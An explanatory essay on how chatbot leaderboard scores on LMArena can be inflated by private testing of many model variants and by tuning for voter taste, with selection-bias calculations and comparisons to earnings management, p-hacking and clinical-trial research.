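By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the public leaderboard to models that people could download, access through an API or use in a public service. LMArena also promised that, from July 2025, it would publish every vote behind the leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce the ranking.

By April 2026, the platform had a rule that specifically addressed the Maverick problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers who want a leaderboard score at launch, before the model is available elsewhere, to confirm in writing that the version on the arena is identical to the one they intend to release. They must then release it within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds that the versions differ, it removes the model until it can test the public one. Scores based on pre-release votes stay marked as preliminary until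 the model has collected enough new votes.

The new votes are a useful safeguard because they come from the public version, and because a variant that scored well by luck in private testing is unlikely to do as well again. The written confirmation is only as reliable as the developer who gives it, unless Arena also tests whether the two versions behave the same way.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep these requirements and still allow developers to test several variants before a release. They no longer include the promise to publish every vote, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the ranking.

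### Why people noticed

People could detect the tuning because of two choices Meta made, not because of a statistical test. Meta disclosed that the arena version was experimental, though many readers missed this, and it let anyone download the released version and compare its answers with the arena version's. If Meta had left out the word "experimental", users might still have noticed the different style, but they would have had more trouble ruling out a setup problem of the kind Al-Dahle described.

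The tuning would have been much harder to see if Meta had released the tuned version. The score would have belonged to the model customers could use, and Meta could truthfully have given the written confirmation that Arena now requires. Users would have found the same long, cheerful answers on Arena and elsewhere, and the leaderboard would have had no untuned Maverick to show how much the tuning had raised the score.

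Researchers could still have measured the model's style, but style alone is poor evidence of tuning for voters. Findeis and colleagues also compared newer models with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 500 arena prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that ranked just above Maverick in April 2025, wrote longer answers than GPT-4o (a strength of 0.74), used more bold and italic text (0.71) and complimented the user more (0.55). These measurements can't show whether Google was tuning for voters or thought its customers liked such answers. By Gemini 3 Pro, the extra compliments had disappeared, but most of the extra formatting remained.

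Releasing the tuned version would also have had a drawback for Meta, because customers would have had to read its answers every day and, according to Zuckerberg, this kind of optimisation had not led to the best product. Entering one version in the arena and releasing another let Meta gain the rank without giving customers the tuned style. Developers who follow Arena's identical-model rule can't do this, so they have to weigh the votes they gain by tuning against any customers they lose. They can still benefit from tuning that voters reward and customers barely notice, and a comparison between the arena and public versions would show no difference.

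## Private testing of many variants: how much does picking the best inflate a score?

Before Meta published a score for Maverick, it had many versions to choose from, including the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues counted. When a developer tests many variants and publishes the best, that variant may really be better at winning votes, and its score is probably also a little lucky. Arena and its critics disagree about how much a developer gains in total, but much of their dispute is about whether the gain from choosing a better variant is an error at all.

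### How the audit found the variants

Arena appears to remove private variants' battles from the vote logs it releases. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote a script that used the site like an ordinary visitor, about 150 times a day from January to March 2025. In nearly all of the 5,864 battles it collected, the script asked both models who they were. It then asked something easy, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from battles where a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have affected the ranking.

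The researchers used the replies to trace 64 private models to ten developers, but could not identify the developers of another 14. Meta had the most on the main leaderboard, with 27, followed by Google with 10 and Amazon with 7. Reka had one, and academic labs had none. The researchers found another 16 from Meta in a smaller sample from the leaderboard for questions about images.

Asking a model who made it is not fully reliable. Some of the platform's own experimental entries replied that they were ChatGPT, so the researchers had to assign them by codename. Most of Meta's 27 variants, though, were identified by repeated replies. The one called "kronus" named Meta or its Llama models 73 times, and excluding the seven variants that gave four or fewer identifying replies would still leave 20.

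It is less certain that Meta was choosing among 27 separate candidates. Two codenames could refer to the same model, or one variant could be an improved version of another. On 12 March, three Meta variants filled 59 of the 304 places in the 152 battles sampled, so Meta was clearly testing several at once. Other variants appeared most often in mid-February or on 19 March, which suggests that Meta also tested in batches. If it used the results of one batch to improve the next, part of its gain came from ordinary development.

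Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had a commercial reason to find fault with the ranking. Cohere had entered its own models since March 2024, and the researchers began the study after noticing that one of those models was getting fewer battles than its rivals. The paper discloses this history, and Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called it "quite a salty paper". Cohere's motive does not change the answers Meta's variants gave when the researchers used a script to ask who had made them.

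### Two live experiments

The researchers also entered models of their own to see how much a second attempt could help. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the platform that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers then compared two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists for release, and each did slightly better on different benchmarks. These versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

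The published intervals show whether luck could explain these gaps. Each identical copy's score has a standard error of about 11 points, which is the average half-width of its interval divided by 1.96. The standard error of the gap between the copies is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 15.3 points.

| Pair | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a gap this large if true scores were equal |
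|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 17 | 15.3 | 27% |
| Different versions | 38 | 17.3 | 3% |

The gap between the identical copies is therefore unsurprising. Arena made this point in its reply, using slightly different scores (1054 and 1069), and noted that the intervals overlapped. But the researchers objected that if a developer could keep only the higher score, ordinary noise would be enough to move it up four places without a better model.

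The gap between the different versions is probably not due to luck alone. Their 95% intervals also overlap, by 5 points, but such intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. The squared gap, minus the part expected from noise, suggests that the true scores of such versions have a standard deviation of about 24 points. One pair is far too little evidence to establish that figure, but it is the study's only live measurement of the spread.

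### How much luck to expect

Suppose a developer tests N identical variants. Each has the same true score, and each measured score has a standard error of *e*. The chance that all N scores fall below some value is lower than the chance that one does, so the highest of them is above the true score on average. For normally distributed noise,

expected luck = m × e

where *m* is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. With 3,000 votes per variant, *e* is 6.3 points. With 1,000 votes it is 11.

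| Variants tested | m | Luck with 3,000 votes each | Luck with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 24.7 |

The first few variants add the most luck to the best score. After that, the number of votes per variant matters more. Going from 10 variants to 50 raises the expected inflation from luck by 46%, while cutting the votes per variant from 3,000 to 1,000 raises it by 73%.

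*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the study, uses essentially the same law. It puts the bias at a constant times √(log M / n), where M is the number of variants and n is the number of battles for each. It calls the result tiny for at most 50 variants and at least 3,000 battles each. At those limits the square root is only 0.036, but converting it to arena points means multiplying by about 491, which gives 18 points.

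Singh and colleagues also get 18 points for 50 identical variants. Both calculations replace *m* with √(2 ln N), which is too high for so few variants. The exact value gives 14 points. Arena reported a gain of about 11 points from its own simulation, which started from real battles. Ties could explain part of the remaining difference, because a tie counts as half a win and results vary less when there are many ties. If a quarter of votes were ties, the expected gain from luck would fall from 14.3 to 12.4 points.

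The two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds to a score. The amount is much less than the 100 points Arena objected to, but it isn't negligible, because 11 points equals a difference of nearly four places when neighbouring models at the top are 3 points apart.

The assumption of 3,000 votes also favours Arena, because many of Meta's variants probably had fewer. At the time, Arena announced the scores of privately tested models after 2,000 votes, and its current minimum is 1,000. The platform had collected about 3 million votes in two years. If they came in evenly, the audit sampled about one battle in 64, and the median Meta variant, with 23 identifying replies, had roughly 1,500 votes. But Meta may have collected more votes on its favourites before choosing, which would have reduced the role of luck in the winning score.

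### Separating luck from real differences

Developers usually test variants that differ in training data or settings, so some really are better at winning votes. Singh and colleagues simulated this case, but their results are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper, because Arena criticises a plot with a 100-point gain in its note.

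Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' true scores would differ, so neither measures what happened on the arena. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 26 points, and a gain of 100 requires about 53. Arena was right to object that this assumption determined the result.

A short calculation separates the two parts of the gain. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. Measured scores vary more than true scores because they also contain noise, so their standard deviation is √(s² + e²). The best of N variants therefore scores m√(s² + e²) above the average variant. If both the true scores and the noise are normally distributed, a share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real on average, and the rest is luck:

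Real gain = m × s² / √(s² + e²)

Luck = m × e² / √(s² + e²)

For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, the results are:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Total gain | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

When variants differ more in quality, the total gain from picking the best is larger, but the part due to luck is smaller because the winner is more likely to have won by being better. If the spread is near the 24 points suggested by Cohere's pair, luck is a small part of the developer's gain.

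Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain as bias. In their example of 50 variants with a standard deviation of 20, they put it at about 56 points and stress that it would remain even with unlimited votes. The exact calculation gives 47 points, of which 4 are luck and 43 would remain because voters prefer the chosen variant. Arena makes this distinction in its note and adds that helping to select the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

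The study has a stronger argument about fairness. In another of its simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test several variants. If developer A's variants average 20 points below developer B's, and A gains 42 points by picking the best of 27, A's entry is expected to score 22 points above B's only entry. The true gap in voter preference would also favor A's entry, by about 18 points on average. But B might have found an even better variant if it had known it could test 27. Unequal access to testing can therefore make the ranking a poor guide to which developer builds better models, even when it fairly reflects which published model voters prefer.

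The tuned version of Maverick scored at least 90 points above the released one. Picking the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would account for about 13 of those points if each variant received 3,000 votes, or 18 if each received 1,500. Even if the variants' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 would beat the average by only 42. Meta therefore probably did more than pick the best of a set of ordinary variants, which fits Zuckerberg's account of deliberate tuning.

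### What Arena said about its rules

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an undisclosed practice that benefited a few preferred developers. Arena answered that its rules had been public since 1 March 2024, and the policy LMSYS published that day does allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future version that every developer may test several variants. That suggests the old policy was unclear on this point, and a developer could have read it without realising that rivals were testing dozens of variants.

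Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more models. It also pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two or three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This is weak evidence of equal access, because some of those nine were part of the study by Singh and colleagues, who say Cohere had never submitted private variants before.

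In its first response, which Willison quotes, the platform said it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. Willison objected that this misses the main point, because a developer can see the scores of all its variants, release the winner and leave the others unpublished. The winner may have scored highest partly by luck, and the rule doesn't correct for that.

Singh and colleagues did not withdraw their main claim. In their paper, they include the calculation for identical variants and accept that the bias eventually disappears in that case, but they treat differing variants as more realistic. They still presented the live experiments and the two-developer simulation in their slides for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference held months after Arena's reply. They did narrow a separate claim about training on arena data by saying in the conference abstract that they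 had measured the gain on a different test.

### Why a real gain may still be voter taste

Arena replied that any sizeable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". That is true only if anything that wins more votes counts as an improvement. The Logic quotes Arena as saying that testing helps developers find the variant "our community likes best", and The Decoder quotes it as calling optimisation for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing".

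The variants' true arena scores may differ because some give more accurate answers, and because some have a layout or tone that voters enjoy. If these two sources of difference are independent, the real gain from choosing by votes splits between them in proportion to their variances. In the example with 27 variants and a standard deviation of 20, the real gain is 38 points. Layout and tone would account for 19 of those points if they made up half the variance, and 29 if they made up three-quarters.

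Developers also decide how their variants differ. Changing a model's tone is usually easier than making it better at mathematics, so a developer who wants a high rank could test ten styles of the same model. Nearly all of the real gain in score would then come from voters' taste in style. If the style voters liked best also made answers less useful, the winning variant could be worse than the average one. More votes from the same kind of users would confirm its lead but wouldn't reveal that the lead came from style or that the answers were less useful.

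### How quickly luck fades

Arena also argued that selection bias quickly goes to zero because the site keeps collecting new votes. The selection doesn't bias these votes, since the developer chose its variant before anyone cast them. If Arena adds n₂ new votes to the existing n₁, about n₁/(n₁ + n₂) of the original bias remains. For the best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the bias falls from 12.7 points to 6.3 after another 3,000 votes, and to 1.3 after another 27,000.

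A popular new model may collect that many votes within months, but developers announce the score it has at launch. Arena proposed marking a score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer could have avoided the label by testing ten. The 2,000-vote threshold might also have been too low. If a model had 3,000 votes from private testing and Arena kept them in the calculation, 60% of the effect of luck on the score would remain after 2,000 more votes.

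The "preliminary" label in Arena's current rules applies no matter how many variants a developer tested, although the rules don't define how many fresh votes are enough. Arena could remove the luck completely by dropping the earlier votes once the model is public, but the score would be noisier. With only 2,000 fresh votes, the interval would extend about 15 points to either side, compared with 10 if Arena kept all 5,000.

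### A test based on fresh votes

The same reasoning gives a test for whether developers published variants that had scored well by luck. For each model that a developer tested privately, a researcher would calculate one score from the votes cast before publication and another from the votes cast afterward. If nobody had selected for luck, the second score would be equally likely to be higher or lower than the first. If developers had published their luckiest variants, scores would fall on average, and the average fall would estimate how much luck had inflated them.

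No published study appears to have run this test on arena votes, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a researcher has 100 models, each the best of 10 variants, with 3,000 votes per model before publication and 3,000 after. Each score has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the change in one model's score has a standard error of 9.0, and the average change across all 100 has a standard error of 0.9. The expected drop after publication is 9.8 points if the variants were identical and 3.0 if their true scores had a standard deviation of 20, so the test would probably detect either.

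The next table shows the test's power to detect drops of this size. The test checks only for a fall in scores and has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Standard deviation of variants' true scores | Expected drop | Power with 1 model | With 10 | With 25 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 25% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 5.2 | 13% | 58% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 9% | 27% | 50% | 95% |

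The test can therefore help check a whole leaderboard, but it is nearly useless as evidence against one developer over one model. Waiting for more votes after publication would help only a little with a single model, because the noise in the original score would remain. A small average drop also wouldn't show that developers had tested few variants, since they could have tested many that differed widely and gained 30 points or more by picking the best.

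### What else could make scores fall

A score can fall after publication even if the original was not lucky. The mix of prompts may change, and a model that does well on English questions may lose ground as more people write in other languages. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. New rivals can also lower a model's score if they are strong on the prompts where it is weak.

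A comparison group would remove much of this problem. Some developers enter a model in the arena only after releasing it, so they have no private scores to choose from. If the privately tested models fell by 3 points more than the comparison models over the same months, changes in the prompts would be a less likely explanation. With 100 models in each group, adding the comparison would reduce the power to detect a 3-point drop from 95% to about 75%.

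The researcher would also have to include every privately tested model, not only those that reached the top of the table. High scores tend to be due partly to luck, so the scores of a group of former leaders would fall even if each developer had tested only one variant.

A developer may update a model after publication without changing its name, or release a different version from the one it tested, as Meta did. If one of the 100 models fell by 90 points for either reason, the average drop would rise by 0.9 points, which is as large as the standard error. Comparing the two versions' answers to the same prompts could identify some of these cases, and using the median drop would limit the effect of the rest.

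Changes to the scoring method matter too. Arena's changelog lists when models joined the leaderboards and when scoring rules changed, so a researcher could divide the votes into the right periods. It would be best to recalculate both scores from the raw votes with the same method, using a fixed group of older models to keep the two scales aligned.

### What data the test needs

An ideal dataset would give the date and outcome of every vote, including those from private testing, match each codename to the model the developer released, and show how many variants each developer tested. Arena has this information or could get it from developers. Outsiders can't assemble it from the public vote logs, because those appear to omit the private battles. The audit by Singh and colleagues links codenames to developers but doesn't show which variant became which product.

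A rougher version can use old copies of the leaderboard, which give each model's score and number of votes on different dates. A later score is approximately an average of the early score and the score from fresh votes, weighted by the number of votes in each. Suppose a model first appeared with a score of 1,400 from 3,000 votes and later had 1,394 from 12,000. The score from the 9,000 new votes alone would be about

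(12,000 × 1,394 − 3,000 × 1,400) / 9,000 = 1,392

so the drop is 8 points, although the published score fell by only 6. The estimate is approximate because Arena also recalculates every other model's strength.

Singh and colleagues assembled a leaderboard history of 243 models, which could be enough to detect a large amount of luck. The main difficulty is knowing which of those models were privately tested. If only half were, the expected drop would be half as large, for example 1.5 points instead of 3. Arena could solve this by publishing a list of privately tested models, even without their scores or the users' prompts.

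### Correcting a winner's score at launch

Statisticians can correct for picking the best variant without waiting for new votes if they know the losing variants' scores. The simplest correction is to widen the confidence intervals. Each interval has to extend about 20 points to either side, instead of 12, for statisticians to be 95% sure that all 27 intervals contain their true scores, including the winner's.

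Another method moves the winner's score toward the average of the variants. Subtracting the variance expected from noise, e², from the variance of the measured scores gives an estimate of s², and s²/(s² + e²) is the share of the winner's lead to keep. If the variants had a standard deviation of 20 points and the winner was 42 points above average, the corrected lead would be 38. This works best with many variants, because two or three scores give a poor estimate of the spread.

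The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed a more precise approach in *Inference on Winners* (2024). One of their methods takes into account that an option wins only if its score beats the runner-up's. It estimates the winner's true score as the one that would make its observed score typical among the cases where it won.

The correction depends heavily on how close the runner-up was. Suppose the winning variant scores 1,410 with a standard error of 6.3. If the runner-up scored 1,390, the winner would almost certainly have won without luck, and its corrected score is still 1,410. If the runner-up scored 1,408, the winner probably needed luck, and its corrected score is about 1,398. When scores are this close, the method can put the winner's corrected score below the runner-up's uncorrected one and give a very wide interval. Andrews and colleagues therefore also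 propose a hybrid method that limits the interval's width.

These methods would work on an arena only if Arena applied them or published the scores of variants that developers dropped. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting the number of private variants and banning the withdrawal of low scores, according to The Logic. Willison asked for a footnote to each leading score giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. The footnote would provide most of the information needed to correct the score, without limiting how many variants developers could test.

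## Company earnings just above zero: testing for a jump in a distribution

The fresh-vote test needs votes that only Arena has. Accounting researchers use a simpler test that needs only a list of published results. It works when people have a strong reason to reach a particular number, such as zero for company earnings. A company about to report a tiny loss can often find a way to report a tiny profit instead. If many companies do this, small losses become rare and small profits common.

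Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found this pattern in reported earnings. They also found unusually few small falls in earnings from one year to the next, and unusually many small rises. They suggested two reasons for companies to care about zero. Lenders, suppliers and others who deal with a company may save effort by checking only whether it made a profit. People may also judge results against a reference point and dislike a small loss more than they value a small gain, as prospect theory, from psychology, suggests.

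Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, use costs and benefits to explain why the effect should be strongest close to zero. The benefit of reporting a profit hardly depends on how small the profit is, but the cost of producing one rises with how far earnings would otherwise fall below zero. Each company therefore has a limit on how far it will raise its earnings, and only companies that would have missed zero by less than their limit will do it. The test can't distinguish accounting choices from operating decisions, or identify which companies adjusted their earnings.

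### Counting companies on each side of zero

A $1 million loss matters more to a small company than to a large one, so researchers usually divide earnings by a measure of size, such as the company's market value at the start of the year. They then group companies into narrow intervals of the resulting ratio. Burgstahler and Dichev used intervals of 0.5% of market value for earnings and 0.25% for changes in earnings.

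If the distribution is smooth, each interval should contain about as many companies as the average of its two neighbours. The standardised difference measures how far an interval departs from that average:

z = (n − (n₁ + n₂)/2) / s

Here *n* is the number of companies in the interval, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers in the two neighbouring intervals, and *s* is the standard error of the numerator. If each interval contains only a small share of all companies, *s* is roughly √(n + (n₁ + n₂)/4). A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

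An example with invented numbers shows how a shortage of losses and an excess of profits appear together:

| Earnings as a share of market value | Companies | Expected from neighbours | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0% to −0.5% | 800 | | |
| −0.5% to 0 | 640 | 950 | −9.3 |
| 0 to 0.5% | 1,100 | 845 | 6.5 |
| 0.5% to 1.0% | 1,050 | | |

The two results are not independent evidence. The intervals are adjacent, so the missing small losses lower the expected number of small profits, and the extra small profits raise the expected number of small losses.

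### More than one target

Companies have targets besides zero earnings. In 1999 François Degeorge, Jayendu Patel and Richard Zeckhauser argued that companies try first to report a profit, then to report a rise in profit, and then to meet stock analysts' forecasts. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, found that this order had probably changed. The jumps at zero earnings and at zero change in earnings had shrunk over time, while the jump at analysts' forecasts had grown.

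Companies also seem to have a reason to push their earnings up to round numbers. Burgstahler and Chuk looked at earnings per share around every multiple of 10 cents from $0.10 to $1.00. At nine of these ten values, significantly more companies than expected landed in the interval just above, and at seven, significantly fewer landed just below.

A researcher looking for a jump must therefore know which number people cared about at the time. Trying many thresholds and reporting the one with the largest jump would produce false alarms.

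### Estimating the height of the distribution on each side

The standardised difference depends on the width of the intervals and uses no data beyond the neighbouring ones. Economists developed more careful methods for a different purpose. They often study a programme by comparing people who barely qualified with people who barely missed out, assuming that the two groups are otherwise alike. This assumption can fail if people can choose their side of the cutoff.

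McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, compares manipulation around a cutoff to a drug trial in which the doctor plans to give the drug to everyone in waiting room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If patients learn of the plan, room A will be crowded. McCrary's test checks for the same crowding on the attractive side of a cutoff.

The researcher first draws a histogram with very narrow bars, none of which crosses the cutoff. On each side separately, the researcher then fits a straight line to the heights of the bars. Bars next to the cutoff get the most weight, and bars further away than a chosen distance, the bandwidth, get none. Each line gives an estimate of the distribution's height at the cutoff, *f₊* just above it and *f₋* just below. The size of the jump is

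θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

If the distribution is 50% higher just above the cutoff than just below it, θ is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Dividing θ by its standard error shows whether chance could explain the jump.

McCrary found no jump at 50% in the Democratic share of the vote in elections to the US House of Representatives, but a clear one in votes on bills within the House. Candidates want to win as much as the backers of a bill do, but they can't control exactly how many people vote for them in a secret ballot. House members vote in public and deal with each other repeatedly, so they can make and keep promises about their votes.

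McCrary calls the first kind of influence partial manipulation and the second complete. Someone with partial control can raise a result, but chance still decides which side of a nearby cutoff it falls on, so the distribution stays smooth. The test also requires people to push results in one direction. If teachers fail some pupils who barely passed an exam and pass equal numbers who barely failed, the changes cancel out and leave no jump.

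A researcher using McCrary's method has to choose both the width of the bars and the bandwidth. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, remove the first choice by replacing the histogram with a running total, the share of observations at or below each value. This curve is steep where observations are common and shallow where they are rare, so its slope is the height of the distribution. They fit a smooth curve to the running total near the cutoff, usually a quadratic, and take its slope there. Doing this separately for the data on each side gives two slopes, and the test statistic is

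T = (f₊ × n₊/n − f₋ × n₋/n) / standard error

Each slope comes from a running total that covers only one side of the cutoff, so it is multiplied by that side's share of the observations, *n₊/n* above and *n₋/n* below. Suppose 600 of 1,000 observations lie above the cutoff, where the slope is 0.06, and 400 lie below it, where the slope is 0.05. The heights are then 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020, so the distribution is 80% higher just above the cutoff than just below it.

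The data can also guide the choice of bandwidth. A wider bandwidth includes more observations, which reduces noise, but a simple curve fits a wide range less well. With a quadratic, the bandwidth that best balances these two errors is proportional to the inverse fifth root of the sample size, so it halves when there are 32 times as many observations.

### Innocent explanations for the jump

Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that the jump at zero came from how researchers had handled the data. One of their objections was that researchers had divided earnings by market value, and investors usually pay less for shares in a company that is losing money. Suppose a company with $5 shares earns 1 cent a share, while another with $1.25 shares loses 1 cent a share. In cents, both are equally close to zero. After division by price, the profit is 0.2% and the loss is 0.8%, so the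 profit stays in the first interval above zero but the loss moves to the second interval below it. Many such cases would produce a shortage of small losses even if no company had adjusted its earnings.

Their other main objection was that researchers had left out some companies, for example those without a market price. If companies with small losses are more likely to be missing from the data, the sample will contain too few of them.

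Durtschi and Easton found no jump when they left earnings in dollars and used intervals of $100,000 for every company. Burgstahler and Chuk replied that this design would hide a jump. An interval should be about as wide as the amount by which a typical company can adjust its earnings. If it is much wider, companies that were too far from zero to adjust will fill it. If it is much narrower, the adjustments will be spread across many intervals. Burgstahler and Chuk divided about 150,000 annual results from 1990 to 2009 into four groups by company size and gave each group its own width:

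| Company size | Median market value | $100,000 as a share of it | Burgstahler and Chuk's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | $7.5 million | 1.33% | $20,000 |
| Second quarter | $50.1 million | 0.20% | $100,000 |
| Third quarter | $235.2 million | 0.04% | $500,000 |
| Largest quarter | $1,983.1 million | 0.005% | $2,500,000 |

With intervals of $100,000, only the second group showed a clear jump, but with the adjusted intervals, all three larger groups did. These earnings were still in dollars, so dividing them by market value can't be the whole cause of the jump.

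The smallest companies also had a large excess just above zero, but Burgstahler and Chuk treat it as inconclusive because the distribution peaked there. An interval at a peak normally contains more companies than the average of its neighbours, so the standardised difference will be large even without manipulation.

Burgstahler and Chuk based their widths on earlier studies and on auditors' rules of thumb for which errors matter. Even so, results are open to doubt when a method finds a jump at some widths and not at others. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) therefore used both the standardised difference and Cattaneo and colleagues' test, which does not use intervals. For US companies before 2002, both methods found a jump at zero.

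The jump's later disappearance also counts against the innocent explanations. In 2002 the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on audits and financial reporting after a series of corporate scandals. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the jump in annual earnings disappeared soon afterwards. Researchers were still dividing earnings by market value and leaving out the same kinds of company, so neither practice is likely to have caused the earlier jump.

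It is less clear that the Act itself removed the jump. The European Union adopted similar rules in 2006, but Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024) found that the jump in Europe remained. In the United States, the jump in quarterly earnings also outlasted the Act, perhaps because US companies don't need to have their quarterly reports audited. In the 2025 study of 829,664 quarterly results, the standardised difference for small losses went from −32.9 before the Act to −9.7 after it, and the jump disappeared only after 2013.

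Dechow and colleagues raised a more difficult problem when they tested whether companies turn small losses into small profits by making favourable accounting estimates. If they do, companies with small profits should have higher discretionary accruals, the part of non-cash earnings that business activity does not predict, than companies with small losses. Companies with small profits did have unusually high discretionary accruals, but so did companies with small losses. The measure may have been too weak to detect the difference, or companies may have reached zero in other ways, including by working harder to meet a clear goal.

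Dechow and colleagues also found some support for the innocent explanations. Stock exchanges prefer to list profitable companies, which seemed to account for part of the jump, and dividing earnings by market value affected its size. The evidence suggests that many companies did aim for zero and reach it, but the height of the jump is a poor estimate of how many did so through accounting choices.

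### Clinical trials and the projects that continue

An excess of good results can also arise because people abandon unpromising projects. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, studied this in drug trials reported to a public US registry. A phase II trial tests a drug on a fairly small group of patients. If the results are good enough, the company may pay for a larger phase III trial, which regulators rely on when deciding whether to approve the drug.

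The study converted each trial's main result into a z-score, which is the drug's measured effect divided by its standard error. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its z-score is above 1.96, so companies have a strong reason to exceed that number. In trials sponsored by drug companies, 45.7% of phase II results and 70.6% of phase III results were above 1.96. In trials sponsored by universities, government agencies and other non-industry bodies, the share was about 35% in both phases.

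Companies would get more good results in phase III simply by dropping the drugs that did badly in phase II, so the increase doesn't by itself show manipulation. Adda and colleagues matched each drug's trials across phases and estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result. They then calculated how many significant phase III results this selection alone would produce.

| Sponsor | Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | Part that selection does not explain |
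|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 percentage points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 percentage points | 18.4 points |

Selection explained less than a third of the rise for smaller companies. For the largest companies, the unexplained part was small enough to be due to chance.

Adda and colleagues also ran Cattaneo and colleagues' test at 1.96 and found a significant jump only in phase III trials by smaller companies. Dropping weak drugs after phase II doesn't readily explain this jump, because a company decides whether to drop a drug before it knows the phase III result. Adda and colleagues think some smaller companies may have concealed results that fell short. As support, they cite the lack of a meaningful jump in the trials' secondary results, which matter much less for approval.

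Unlike a drug company after phase II, a developer that tests models on an arena can see a variant's score before deciding whether to release it. If developers tend to drop variants that score just below a rival, the published leaderboard will contain too few models in that range. The distribution would then have a jump even if every published score were an honest count of votes for the model that customers get. The jump would show that developers had based their release decisions on the ranking, not that they had tuned any model for voters.

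### Why picking the best leaves no jump

Researchers who want a significant result may try several analyses and report the most favourable one, a practice called p-hacking. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

*The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) compares two ways of p-hacking. Some researchers try different analyses and stop as soon as one gives a p-value below 0.05. This leaves a jump at 0.05, because many p-values that would have been just above it are replaced by ones below it. Others run all their analyses and report the lowest p-value. This shifts the whole distribution toward lower values but leaves it smooth, so it is much harder to detect.

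An earlier paper, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021), *Detecting p-hacking*, gives the formula for the lowest of M independent p-values. If *g(p)* is the height of the distribution for a single analysis and *G(p)* is the chance that a single p-value is below *p*, the new height is

M × (1 − G(p))^(M−1) × g(p)

If there is no real effect, a researcher might run M independent analyses and report only the lowest p-value. For that value to be near *p*, one of the M analyses must give a p-value near *p* and the other M − 1 must give higher ones, so its density is M(1 − *p*)^(M − 1). This density has no jump at 0.05. With ten analyses, the chance of reporting a significant result rises from 5% to 40%, yet a test for a jump at 0.05 would find nothing.

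Elliott and colleagues found another way to detect this. They proved that, for a common kind of one-sided test, honest research can't raise the distribution of p-values above a certain height, whatever the true effects are. At 0.05 the limit is 3.9 times the height of a flat distribution. In the example with ten analyses it is 6.3 times as high, so a researcher with enough data could detect the practice. An arena has no comparable limit, because the true strengths of new models could follow almost any distribution.

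A developer with several variants can use the same two strategies. Suppose each variant has an even chance of scoring above a rival. The developer could test them one at a time and publish the first to beat the rival, or the best if none does. Or it could test them all and publish the best. The table compares how often published scores would fall just above and just below the rival's score.

| Variants available | Ratio if the developer stops at the first success | Ratio if it always publishes the best |
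|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 1.0 |

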